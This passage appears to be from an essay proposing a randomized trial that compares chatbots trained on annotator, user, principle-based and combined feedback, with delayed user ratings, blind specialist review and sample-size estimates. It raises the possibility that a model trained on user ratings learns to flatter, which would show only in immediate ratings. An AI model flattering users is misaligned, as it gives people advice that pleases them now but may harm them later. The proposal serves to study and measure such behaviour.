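A fair trial would train four copies of the same fine-tuned model on the same prompts, each with a different signal. The first would learn from ordinary annotators, the second from users' ratings and follow-up messages, the third from judges who apply written principles, and the fourth from users' feedback within limits set by those principles. The researchers would then randomly assign new users with real questions to the four models.

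Users would need to rate the answer immediately and again a month later, when they knew more about how the advice had turned out. Specialists who knew each user's circumstances, but not which model had answered, would also need to judge whether the advice was sound.

If users' knowledge of their situation matters most, the model trained on their feedback should do best on immediate ratings, later ratings and specialists' judgments. If flattery is the bigger problem, it should do best only on the immediate ratings. Specialists should prefer the model trained on principles if unstated values caused most of the harm, but rate it no higher than the annotators' model if missing facts did. The combined model would be worth the extra resources only if it beat both of the simpler ones.

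Two additions would test the objection about discretion. A second team of judges would apply the same principles without consulting the first, and the first team would also apply a different set of principles. If changing the judges altered the model as much as changing the principles did, outsiders would learn little about the values in the model from the published principles alone.

Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of users who are still satisfied after a month would take about 1,250 replies per model. If half the users answered the later survey, the study would need about 10,000 users across the four main models. People who lost a job or had to leave the country might be the least likely to reply, so the researchers should pay for replies and make a special effort to reach those who don't answer.

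The trial could show which model gives sounder advice, but it couldn't settle whether a chatbot should value loyalty to an employer. If the specialists and the users disagreed about that, the developer would still have to decide whose judgment to follow, and should make that choice public.
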